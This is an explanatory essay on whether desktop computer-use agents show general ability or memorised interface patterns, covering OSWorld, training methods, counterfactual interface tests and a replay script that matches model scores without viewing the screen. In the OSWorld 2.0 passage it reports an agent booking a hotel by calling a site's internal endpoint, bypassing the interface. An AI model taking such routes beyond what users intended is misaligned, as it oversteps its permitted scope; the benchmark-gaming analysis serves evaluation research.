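# Desktop interaction in frontier models: general agency or memorised interface patterns

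## How models operate a desktop, and what is in dispute

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with its supporting software, that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. Anthropic released one in October 2024 and OpenAI followed in January 2025. The strongest models now score above the human baseline on OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, but researchers disagree about what that score means. It may reflect agency, meaning that the models choose actions for their expected effect on a goal and change them when the effects or the facts change. Or the models may be reusing what they learned in training about how common software looks and what to click in it.

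### One small task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 everyday tasks on a real operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can return to a saved state. The research institute Epoch AI describes one of these tasks in its review of the benchmark. The task starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, and the whole instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

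The model operates that computer only through a harness, the software that supplies a model with its observations, tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Computer use tool*, describes the exchange. The model receives the instruction and a list of tools with names such as `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`, and replies with a request to use one or more of them. The harness carries out the request, sends back the result and calls the model again.

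For the slides, the model might start by requesting a screenshot, which shows menus along the top, a column of slide thumbnails on the left and the current slide in the middle. The last slides are out of view, so the model requests a scroll over the column, and a new screenshot shows the bottom of it. The model then outputs a left click with the pixel coordinates of the second-to-last thumbnail, and the harness moves the pointer there and clicks. The model next requests a click on the last thumbnail with the Shift key held down, which selects both slides, then clicks on the Slide menu and its duplicate entry. A new screenshot shows two more thumbnails. The model outputs a text reply stating that the job is finished, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool request. Researchers call the recorded sequence of observations and actions a trajectory.

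When the model finishes, the test software saves the presentation, copies it out of the virtual machine and scores it by running a script that compares it with the intended end state. Epoch AI points out that intermediate steps do not count, so a model is not penalised for taking an unusual route. Most OSWorld tasks are about as small as this one. The median task needs a minimum of six clicks, text entries and keyboard commands, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20, according to a count that Epoch AI cites.

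The model works from still screenshots. In *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024), Anthropic compared this view to a flipbook and warned that the model could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots. Current models can also send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, and the model usually receives the results only at the end of the batch. Long runs also strain memory, so the harness in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) discards the oldest ten screenshots whenever twenty have accumulated. Most benchmarks barely test these limits. According to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026), existing benchmarks consist almost entirely of tasks that an agent can solve from static screenshots.

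### Screen, command line, or both

OSWorld gives the model a full screenshot, including the pointer, and optionally an accessibility tree, the text description of windows, buttons and labels that operating systems maintain for aids such as screen readers. The model can take any mouse or keyboard action, and it can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Declaring it impossible is the right answer for about 8% of the tasks, usually because the application does not support what the task asks for.

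A screen-only agent receives only the image, so it has to find the target in the picture and turn it into coordinates. Researchers call this step grounding. An accessibility tree removes much of this work by listing the controls as text. A hybrid agent also has a command line, so it can often bypass the interface. For example, it could duplicate the slides with a short Python script that edits the presentation file, and the scoring script would give it the same score as if it had clicked the thumbnails.

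Hybrids became popular because long sequences of screen actions are slow and break easily (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learn from Move*), and code can replace many of them. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude models typically use a command-line tool and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard.

Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score about 78% as screen-based agents on the current version of the benchmark. Inside command-line coding harnesses, with no specialised control of the graphical interface, the same models scored 54.0% and 49.9%, or 71.8% and 68.5% on the post's audited count. So a large part of the benchmark can be solved with little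 use of the graphical interface, and a high score from an agent that can use both the screen and the terminal is weak evidence that it operates graphical software well until someone inspects its trajectories.

### Training

The dispute depends on what a model has already encountered in training, so the way developers train these agents matters. Developers first pretrain the model on enormous collections of text and images, which typically include software manuals, forum answers and pictures of common programs. A pretrained model may well have learned that Impress has a Slide menu before it has ever controlled a mouse.

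Developers then teach the model to find things on a screen. Software can generate the training examples automatically, because a program stores the name and position of each of its buttons and can pair them with a screenshot. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an early system called SeeClick, in which this kind of training also improved performance on whole tasks. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, agents two years ago relied on marks overlaid on the screenshot or on a separate model that located the target. Today a single model writes the coordinates as ordinary text.

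In the next stage, models learn to imitate trajectories. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a strong "teacher" model works through tasks, the developers may filter the resulting trajectories, and a second model is trained to produce the teacher's action at each point. This reliably raises scores, but it doesn't show what the second model has learned. A model that has learned what the duplicate command does will match the teacher, but so will one that has learned only which click tends to follow which picture.

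In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without being shown the steps, an automatic check grades the outcome, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) credits this method for the model's reasoning, and The Decoder quotes Fulford, of OpenAI, as calling the scale of the data "minuscule" compared with what pretraining uses. Trial and error gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which clean demonstrations do not. But it does not guarantee generality. If a practice task always opens on the same screen, a model that follows a fixed routine earns the same reward as one that understands the task. Outsiders rarely know which programs and starting screens a commercial model has practised on.

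### Three positions

*Skill with interfaces is general and carries over to new software.* OpenAI took this view when it launched its agent, describing a universal interface that would let a model navigate "any software tool designed for humans". Anthropic had already reported surprise at how well training on a few simple programs generalised. Aggarwal and Welleck go furthest, concluding that grounding, precise clicking and exploration "already carry over" to tasks about physical space. They wrote programs that display three-dimensional scenes and videos on a screen, had an ordinary computer-use agent operate them, and won prizes in four competitions on navigation and on marking out objects. The result is striking, but the agent received instructions for each program, and specialised models inside the software handled some of the difficult steps, such as tracing an object's outline after the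 agent had clicked on it. The controls were also mostly familiar buttons and keyboard shortcuts, even though the tasks were unusual.

OpenAI's announcement also contains evidence against the strong form of the company's view. The agent succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on an unfamiliar web-based text editor, and OpenAI wrote that it struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. That was an early model, so the result doesn't show how later models perform.

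*Scores largely reflect familiar patterns.* An interface pattern is a regular link between how software looks or is named and what to do with it, such as "the gear icon opens settings". Pattern reuse is success that depends on such links, or on whole action sequences seen in training, and that stops when they no longer hold. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) make this case about static benchmarks, in which a task always starts from the same state, in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They argue that these tests largely measure knowledge of the correct action sequence, and support this with a script that scores well without any input from the screen. They grant that the tasks themselves exercise real capabilities.

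*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), by the start-up Steelman Labs, takes a harsher view, arguing that today's agents mostly avoid the interface and that their methods do not generalise to real graphical work. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of longer tasks. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent the booking there directly. Steelman Labs is developing a rival approach, so it has a reason to portray the current one as a dead end. The benchmark's own paper, *OSWorld2.0*, diagnoses the failures differently, finding that agents mainly lose track of constraints, miss information and skip checks, rather than struggle with basic control of the interface. Avoiding an interface is also a different fault from memorising one, though both can let an agent score well without any skill at unfamiliar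 screens.

*Competence combines general skill with memorised patterns, and the useful question is how much of each.* Gu and colleagues distinguish "semantic learning", in which an agent learns what a tool does, from an "interface shortcut", in which it repeats habits tied to the tool's name or format. When they renamed the tools, agents trained on trajectories often lost a good part of their gains from training, but frequently still did better than untrained agents. These agents typed commands and did not look at screenshots, so the proportions may well differ on a desktop. Epoch AI reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about OSWorld. It attributes much of the rise in scores to better computer use, but says that edits to the tasks, skill with the terminal, and luck or judgement in interpreting vague instructions may also have contributed.

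### The claim under test

People who hope to settle the question usually appeal to novel interfaces. They argue that a model cannot handle a sufficiently novel interface by recall, so success on one shows general reasoning. The premise about recall is much stronger than the inference from success to general reasoning.

Lu and colleagues give the premise an exact form. Grant the agent all the background knowledge it could want, including the conventions of graphical software and even the family of rules by which a control might behave. Let *D* stand for everything the agent has observed so far in the current attempt. Now suppose the interface has a hidden property *z*, fixed for the length of the attempt, and let *A\** be the action that the goal requires next. Recall cannot select that action if *z* has two possible values for which

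*D*(*z*₁) = *D*(*z*₂), but *A\**(*z*₁) ≠ *A\**(*z*₂).

Two values of a hidden setting can produce identical screens but require different actions. Lu and colleagues add that some trial action must produce different responses under the two values, since otherwise exploring would not help. For example, an object might travel half as far as the mouse in one attempt and twice as far in another. The opening screenshots are identical, but moving the object 200 pixels takes 400 pixels of mouse movement in the first case and 100 in the second. Memory of past software cannot reveal which case applies, but a test drag of 40 pixels can, because the object moves either 20 pixels or 80.

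This is a demanding standard, and most software that people would call new doesn't meet it. If a program's gear icon still opens the settings, an agent can reuse a familiar pattern even if it has never encountered that program before. The claim therefore depends mostly on how "sufficiently" is defined.

The inference is weaker because an agent that cannot remember the answer to the dragging puzzle may still remember a method. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles could have learned to drag a little, measure and scale up, a routine that would succeed on every new value of *z*. Whether that counts as general reasoning depends on how far the routine works beyond the puzzles it was learned from, and success on another puzzle of the same family does not show this.

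A single success rate is even less informative about how an agent completes tasks. Three agents asked to duplicate the two slides could each work differently. One might read the thumbnails and menus and work out what to click, another might reproduce a sequence from a nearly identical training example, and a third might edit the file with a script. All three would produce the same presentation and each score one point, and averaging over hundreds of tasks doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An agent that solves 78 tasks out of 100 might still solve 75 of those 78 if the menus were rearranged, or it might solve only 10, and the success rate can't distinguish between these cases.

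The number also combines different kinds of variation. D'Oro and colleagues separate variation in an agent's choices, which differ from run to run on an identical screen, from variation in the data, appearance and starting state it faces. A test with one fixed starting state per task can measure how reliably an agent solves that problem, but not whether it would succeed from another starting state. Tasks within one application share menus and routes, so successes tend to cluster, and the margin of error is wider than it would be if the tasks were independent. Distinguishing the three positions requires at least a second measurement, on an interface that differs from the original in a known way.

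## What evidence would separate general ability from pattern reuse

Suppose agents A and B each solve 70% of the tasks on a desktop test. The testers then move the menus, rename the commands and set the same tasks again. Agent A now solves 68% and agent B solves 5%. The original scores didn't reveal this difference because general ability and pattern reuse explained them equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

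The altered interface supplies a second number, the drop:

drop = score on the original interface − score on the altered interface

The drop is 2 points for A and 65 points for B. A small drop is informative only if the alteration breaks the pattern that the agent might be using. For example, a script that replays recorded clicks at fixed positions has no general ability, but its score wouldn't drop if the testers changed the colours and left every button in place. A's result is therefore good evidence that A doesn't depend on the old menu positions and command names, but it provides little evidence about anything the testers left unchanged.

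### How large a drop is large

An alteration can also make a task harder for everyone. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% on the original interface to 50% on the altered one. If people's success rate falls by 18 points, from 90% to 72%, nearly all of the agent's 20-point drop probably reflects a more awkward interface. If people fall only from 90% to 88%, the difficulty of the new interface doesn't explain 18 points of the agent's drop.

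Someone who has used PowerPoint for years will look for a command in its old place after it moves. A human baseline therefore includes some pattern reuse, and an agent that matches it has shown only that it depends on familiar layouts no more than people do.

Testers can also compare the trained agent with the same model without that training. Suppose altering the interface lowers the trained agent's success rate from 70% to 50% and the untrained model's from 30% to 25%. Training adds 40 points on the original interface and 25 on the altered one, so 15 of the 40 points depended on features that the testers changed. This comparison is unreliable when the untrained model scores close to zero, because a model that solves 3% of tasks can't lose more than 3 points.

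Scores also vary by chance between runs. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the difference between two runs on the *same* interface has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A's drop of 2 points is well within that range, while B's drop of 65 points is ten times the standard deviation. The excess drop of 18 points combines four noisy scores, and its standard deviation is about 8 points on the same assumption, so a single run of each would be suggestive at best. An agent that always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30 would show no run-to-run noise, so testers have to repeat the original test to measure the noise.

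### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this logic to text-only language models. They took 11 familiar tasks and wrote "counterfactual" versions, which keep the reasoning procedure but change a background condition. For example, addition normally uses base 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 8 + 1 is written as 10, but the method of adding columns and carrying is the same. A model should manage both bases if it has learned the method, but not if it has only memorised sums.

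GPT-4 answered 100% of two-digit additions correctly in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When told to think step by step, it scored 98.2% and 38.6%. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores don't show how current agents perform, but the same experimental design can be used for desktop tasks.

A comprehension check helps show whether a model misunderstood a changed rule or understood it but couldn't apply it reliably. A model might fail at base 9 arithmetic because it overlooked the instruction and worked in base 10, so Wu and colleagues also asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing the base but hardly any arithmetic. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. In a task about locating objects on a map, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9% when they rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, although it could state the rotated directions perfectly.

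Their programming task, which used an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, shows how an average can hide much of a drop. GPT-4's score over the whole set of problems fell from 87.4% to 68.2%, but many of those problems don't depend on where counting starts. On the ones that do, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Desktop tests have the same weakness, because renaming the Slide menu makes no difference to an agent that duplicates slides by editing the file from the command line.

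Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could adapt to the changed rules if they had enough time, but they did not test a human baseline. They also concede that they could not always keep the difficulty equal. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which favours the mixed position in the dispute over computer use.

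### Counting the practice behind a score

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 worked examples. One example raised its base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. On Chollet's account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the speed of recovery matters more than the size of the drop.

Chollet argues that a high score at a task reveals little by itself, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

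skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of the shortest test-passing program that you would still have to write if you already had the system as it was before training and the shortest program that handles the practice tasks perfectly. When the test repeats the practice, nothing is left to write, so the difficulty is 0 and a perfect score contributes nothing.

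As a rough illustration, suppose two agents reach the same skill (0.7) on tasks of the same difficulty (0.5), starting with the same prior knowledge (0.2). An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. If one needs 0.2 units of relevant experience, its result is (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or about 0.88. If the other needs 1.8 units, its result is (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 1.8), or about 0.18.

Testing agents this way requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, a fixed allowance of practice, and a list of the knowledge the tasks assume. Chollet's own test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, gives about three worked examples per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, uses games without instructions.

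Nobody outside the companies can calculate the denominator of the formula for a commercial computer-use agent, because the companies keep the amount and content of its training secret. Outsiders can still test several agents on an unfamiliar program, allow each the same number of attempts and compare how quickly they improve.

Another reasonable objection is that, under this definition, an agent that had practised on nearly all existing software could do most of the office work people want from it and still count as unintelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. His distinction is still useful here because it separates wide coverage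 of existing software from the ability to learn new software, and companies' claims about "any software" require the ability to learn.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it would not do anything different if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent.

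Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that steps right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose a tester changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Stepping right now succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and stepping left with probability 0.70. A mouse that chooses steps for their effects switches to the left and keeps its 70% success rate, while one with a habit of going right falls to 30%. Before the change, both mice stepped right and succeeded 70% of the time.

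Kenton and colleagues add that the mouse in their example has to be aware of the change, for instance through repeated trials. Likewise, if a tester secretly reverses the scroll direction on a desktop and grades only the first scroll, even an ideal agent fails. In a fair test, the agent sees the result of its action and is graded on what it does next.

Changing what a button does complements the tests that change its appearance. A capable agent should choose the same command when only the appearance changes, but choose differently when the effect changes. The replay script ignores the screen, so it passes the colour test but fails as soon as its clicks stop having the expected effects.

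The definition is awkward to apply to a trained model. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning generally doesn't count as an agent, because its developers freeze it after training and it no longer adapts. The training process does count, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A computer-use model normally has frozen weights too, but it also receives the record of its current attempt, so it can scroll the other way after seeing the page move in the wrong direction. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether its "policy" is the fixed rule that turns records into actions or the way it is operating this particular program by the tenth step. The second meaning is the relevant one for unfamiliar software.

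### Whether a capable agent must have a model of its software

An agent that chooses actions for their effects presumably needs some way to predict those effects. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists loose uses of the term *world model* that range from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, for every current state and action.

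They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance by at most a fraction *δ*. They show that an outsider could then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For a transition with true probability *p*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

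The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two incompatible ways. An agent that reliably does nearly as well as possible must choose the likelier one, so the odds can be estimated from enough of its choices. With *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error in the estimate is about 0.25 for goals of ten steps and 0.07 for goals of a hundred. Competence over ten steps therefore guarantees only a crude model. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model at all.

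The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. A desktop violates most of these assumptions. The screen doesn't show what is on the clipboard, a permanently lost file can't be restored, and software updates change the rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on uniformly good performance.

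The bigger limitation for computer use is that the theorem concerns new *goals* in one environment. An agent could learn an excellent model of LibreOffice Impress from thousands of hours of practice and still fail in a program with different rules. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changed environments, and argue that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. If an agent achieves many new multi-step goals in Impress, a tester can reject the idea that it is replaying stored sequences, but can't conclude from the theorem that its skill extends beyond Impress.

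### What counts as a new interface

"Novel interface" can mean at least four things, which the slide task from OSWorld can illustrate. The *appearance* is new if the duplicate command has a different name, icon or position. Gu and colleagues made this kind of change when they renamed tools but kept the descriptions of what the tools do. The *data* are new if the presentation has 60 slides instead of 12, or opens with a dialogue box in the way. The *control rule* is new if dragging a slide moves it twice as far as before. Lu and colleagues built the LatentGUIWorld benchmark around hidden rules like this, with three levels of evidence that an agent has to gather. The *goal* is new if the user wants the last two slides duplicated in reverse order, a request that may never have occurred in training even though every step is familiar.

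A newly written program may differ from older software in all four ways or in hardly any. If it differs in all four and the agent fails, testers can't tell which difference caused the failure. They learn more by changing one thing at a time.

Whether a task is new also depends on the model's training data. Chollet asks for tasks that are new to the developers as well, since developers can build their own knowledge of a test into a system. Dark colour schemes are very common, and a mirrored layout that looks exotic to an English speaker is normal in Arabic and Hebrew software. Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how rare their altered conditions were in the training data, so the true gap could be larger than the one they measured.

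Comparing common alterations of a task with rare ones can partly separate general ability from memory. In arithmetic without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which appear often in computing. It scored 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which are rarer but closer to base 10. When scores depend on how common a condition is rather than how far it departs from the familiar one, memory is a likely reason. Desktop testers could similarly compare common and rare layouts. They could also generate names and positions at random after a model's release. This would rule out memory of those particular screens, but not practice on screens from a similar generator.

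As with the dragging puzzle, an agent may succeed on a truly new screen by reusing a method, and methods differ in how abstract they are. Compare four things that an agent might have learned:

- Click 400 pixels from the left and 30 from the top.
- Click the word "Slide".
- Look for commands that act on an object in a menu named after that object.
- Try something harmless, see what changed and adjust.

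Each of these methods still works after changes that break the ones above it. Moving the menu breaks reliance on a fixed position, renaming it breaks the search for "Slide", and replacing menus with gestures breaks reliance on the convention about menu names. Trying things out works almost anywhere that offers feedback, and most people would call it a general ability. It makes more sense to ask which changes an agent's methods can handle than to look for a point where patterns end and real ability begins.

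### Failures of eyesight and aim

An agent can interpret an altered interface correctly and still miss the button. Suppose a task takes six clicks, each click lands correctly 98% of the time, and one miss ruins the attempt. The agent's success rate is then 0.98⁶, or 89%. If the new icons are smaller and accuracy falls to 93% per click, the success rate falls to 0.93⁶, or 65%, a drop of 24 points with no change in the agent's knowledge of the software. Real agents can recover from some misses, so the effect would usually be smaller, but longer tasks make it worse.

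Testers can keep the size, contrast and spacing of controls constant. They can also run a comprehension check before the real task, asking the agent to read each label on the altered screen and click on specified controls. If the agent does both well but then fails the task, the cause is something other than difficulty reading the screen or clicking accurately. Testers can also supply the accessibility tree, a text list of the controls, which largely removes vision from the comparison.

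A tester who uses these checks to exclude every task where the agent misread the screen could also exclude some of the best evidence that the agent depends on familiar screens. An agent may easily find an ordinary gear icon because it has encountered millions of them, but struggle to find an unfamiliar icon that is just as large and clear. That is both a failure of perception and a sign of pattern reuse. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a model that passes their check under the usual rules but fails it under altered ones may be overfitted to the usual rules.

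### Predictions

The table lists the results expected under each hypothesis and the other causes a tester would have to rule out. "Excess drop" means the part of a drop beyond that of a suitable baseline, counted only when it is clearly larger than the noise.

| Test | If the agent mainly reuses patterns | If its ability is general | Other causes of a misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface, unchanged | High score | High score | None needed: the result fits both hypotheses |
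| New names, icons or positions, same functions | Large excess drop | Little or no excess drop | Small or unclear icons; a command-line route that avoids the change |
| Same program, new files or starting screen | Large drop if it replays sequences, small drop if it knows the menus | Little or no excess drop | Harder or longer files |
| Changed effect of an action, with feedback | Repeats the old action after it has failed | First attempt may fail, later ones improve | Imprecise movements; practice on similar puzzles |
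| New multi-step goal in a familiar program | Fails when familiar steps need a new order | Scores close to those on familiar goals of equal length | A detailed model of that one program |
| Unfamiliar program, fixed number of attempts | Improves slowly or not at all | Improves within a few attempts | Hidden similarity to software used in training |

An agent that combines general skill with memorised patterns would show intermediate drops, probably of different sizes in different rows. For instance, it might cope with renamed menus but still drag an object the wrong distance. A large excess drop is strong evidence that the agent depends on whatever the testers changed, provided that it could see and click the new controls. A small excess drop is weaker evidence of general ability, because the agent may be relying on a regularity that the testers left in place.

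## A replay script that never looks at the screen

OSWorld gives an agent the same tasks from the same starting points every time. D'Oro and colleagues used this to match a leading model's score with a program that receives no image of the screen.

### How OSWorld checks a task

Xie and colleagues wrote the 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a free Linux operating system, drawing on forum questions, tutorials and older benchmarks. The tasks use common programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the GIMP image editor and the LibreOffice suite, and 101 of them need more than one program. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking them.

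A configuration file prepares the machine before each attempt. It downloads documents, opens programs and sometimes positions the cursor, so the agent often starts in the middle of a job. The scoring script then checks only the result, not whether the agent looked at the screen along the way. If the instruction is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script searches the browser's cookie data for entries from amazon.com. If the instruction is to copy and rename a spreadsheet page, the script compares the saved file with a correct one.

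### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not used these programs or seen the tasks before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks and typically took just under two minutes per task. Someone who uses LibreOffice every day might well do better. The best model in the original study was GPT-4, which scored 12.24% working from a text description of the screen. No model working from screenshots alone got above 6%.

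In July 2025 the group that maintains the benchmark released a corrected version, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes. The group had dealt with about 300 reported problems, and it began running other developers' agents itself so that their scores would be comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to August 2026. The main steps were:

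| Date | System | Score | How it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Text description of the screen |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Screen and code |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Screen and code, choosing from ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Screen only |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Screen and code |
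| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Screen only |

In December 2025, Agent S3 achieved the first verified score above the human baseline. It beat the baseline by a quarter of a point, with ten attempts per task. In April 2026, the models Holo3 and Kimi K2.6 passed the baseline with a single attempt per task and no separate channel for running code. Epoch AI treats OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long tasks, as a separate and harder benchmark.

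The human and model scores are only roughly comparable. XLANG Lab carried the human figure over from the original study, so the students attempted the tasks before the 300 corrections and the models attempted them afterwards. Some corrections made the scoring more lenient, for example by accepting valid solutions previously marked wrong, and people would presumably have gained from those too. The harness also affects the score. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), which lists developers' self-reported scores, Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and later 85.4% with a revised harness. The highest score listed in October 2026 was 86.1%, which Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max.

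### What the tasks demand

By Epoch AI's count, nearly half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. Some are meant for the command line, such as one about force-quitting a frozen word processor. Others look like work with a mouse but can be done mostly in code. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once an agent has found out which spreadsheet is open, it can do this with a few lines of Python. Even if its harness includes no tool for running code, an agent can open a terminal window on the desktop and type. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets in such a harness. A "screen only" label on a leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent did the work by clicking.

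Interpreting the instruction is sometimes the hardest part. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a fair question. They also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the user says the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks to zoom out "a little bit", but the script accepts any reduction, including one from 260% to an unreadable 10%. In another, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th, and the script also requires a pickup time of noon, which the user never mentioned. With this many errors, a difference of two or three points between agents near the top is very weak evidence of which is better at using a computer.

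The replay experiment exposed a weakness that would remain even if maintainers fixed every faulty script and vague instruction.

### Playing back a recording

For each task, D'Oro and colleagues took a successful trajectory from a leading model and kept only the actions. For the slide-duplicating task, these might be a scroll and a few clicks at fixed coordinates. Their script repeats the actions in order. It takes no screenshots, so it would keep clicking even if a dialogue box covered the slides. The script is about one megabyte.

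They tried it on three benchmarks. MobileWorld has 201 tasks on Android phones. They used 96 and left out the others, which needed online services the team lacked credentials for, ran unreliably on its machines or were broken. DigiWorld, their own benchmark, is also for Android and changes the apps between attempts.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
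|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

D'Oro and colleagues write that the script "outperforms" the models on the first two benchmarks, but its OSWorld result is closer to a tie. On some 360 tasks, chance alone moves a score of 70% by about 2.4 points in either direction, and Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 72.7%, which is higher than the script's. A tie is still striking for a program that never looks at the screen.

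### Why replay works

The script's score on a fixed test follows from a short proof that uses pass@*k*, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Assume that a task always opens in the same state, *s*₀, and that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. Suppose the model once succeeded with the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, which led from *s*₀ through the states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on to a final state *s*ₙ that the scoring script accepted. A replay script that repeats these actions from *s*₀ will pass through the same states and end in *s*ₙ, so it will succeed every time.

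The script can fail a task only if it has no recording of a success, which happens when all *k* of the model's attempts failed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

probability that the replay succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is also the probability that the model solves the task at least once in *k* attempts. Averaged over the tasks, the script's expected score therefore equals the model's expected pass@*k*.

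If a model solves a task 40% of the time, five recorded attempts will all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, so a script that replays a recorded success will solve the task with probability 0.922. On a test made up of such tasks, the model would score 40% and the script 92%. Recording ten attempts would raise the script's score to 99.4%. For a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries, 230 attempts give a 90% chance of recording at least one success. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that anyone can solve a fixed benchmark almost completely by running an agent often enough, provided that the agent has some chance of solving every task.

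The script gains nothing from extra attempts when the model's results never vary. Suppose another model always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60. It also scores 40%, but a script built from its recordings scores 40% however many attempts go into it. How far a script outscores the model it was built from therefore depends on how inconsistent the model is and how many attempts the testers recorded, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model has memorised.

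D'Oro and colleagues don't report how many attempts they recorded, so the size of the leads is hard to interpret. If they recorded one attempt per task, the script and the model would have the same expected score. The nine-point lead on MobileWorld may therefore reflect several attempts per task, though with only 96 tasks, luck could explain much of it. The tie on OSWorld could mean that they recorded few attempts, that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to solve the same tasks every time, or that some recordings stopped working.

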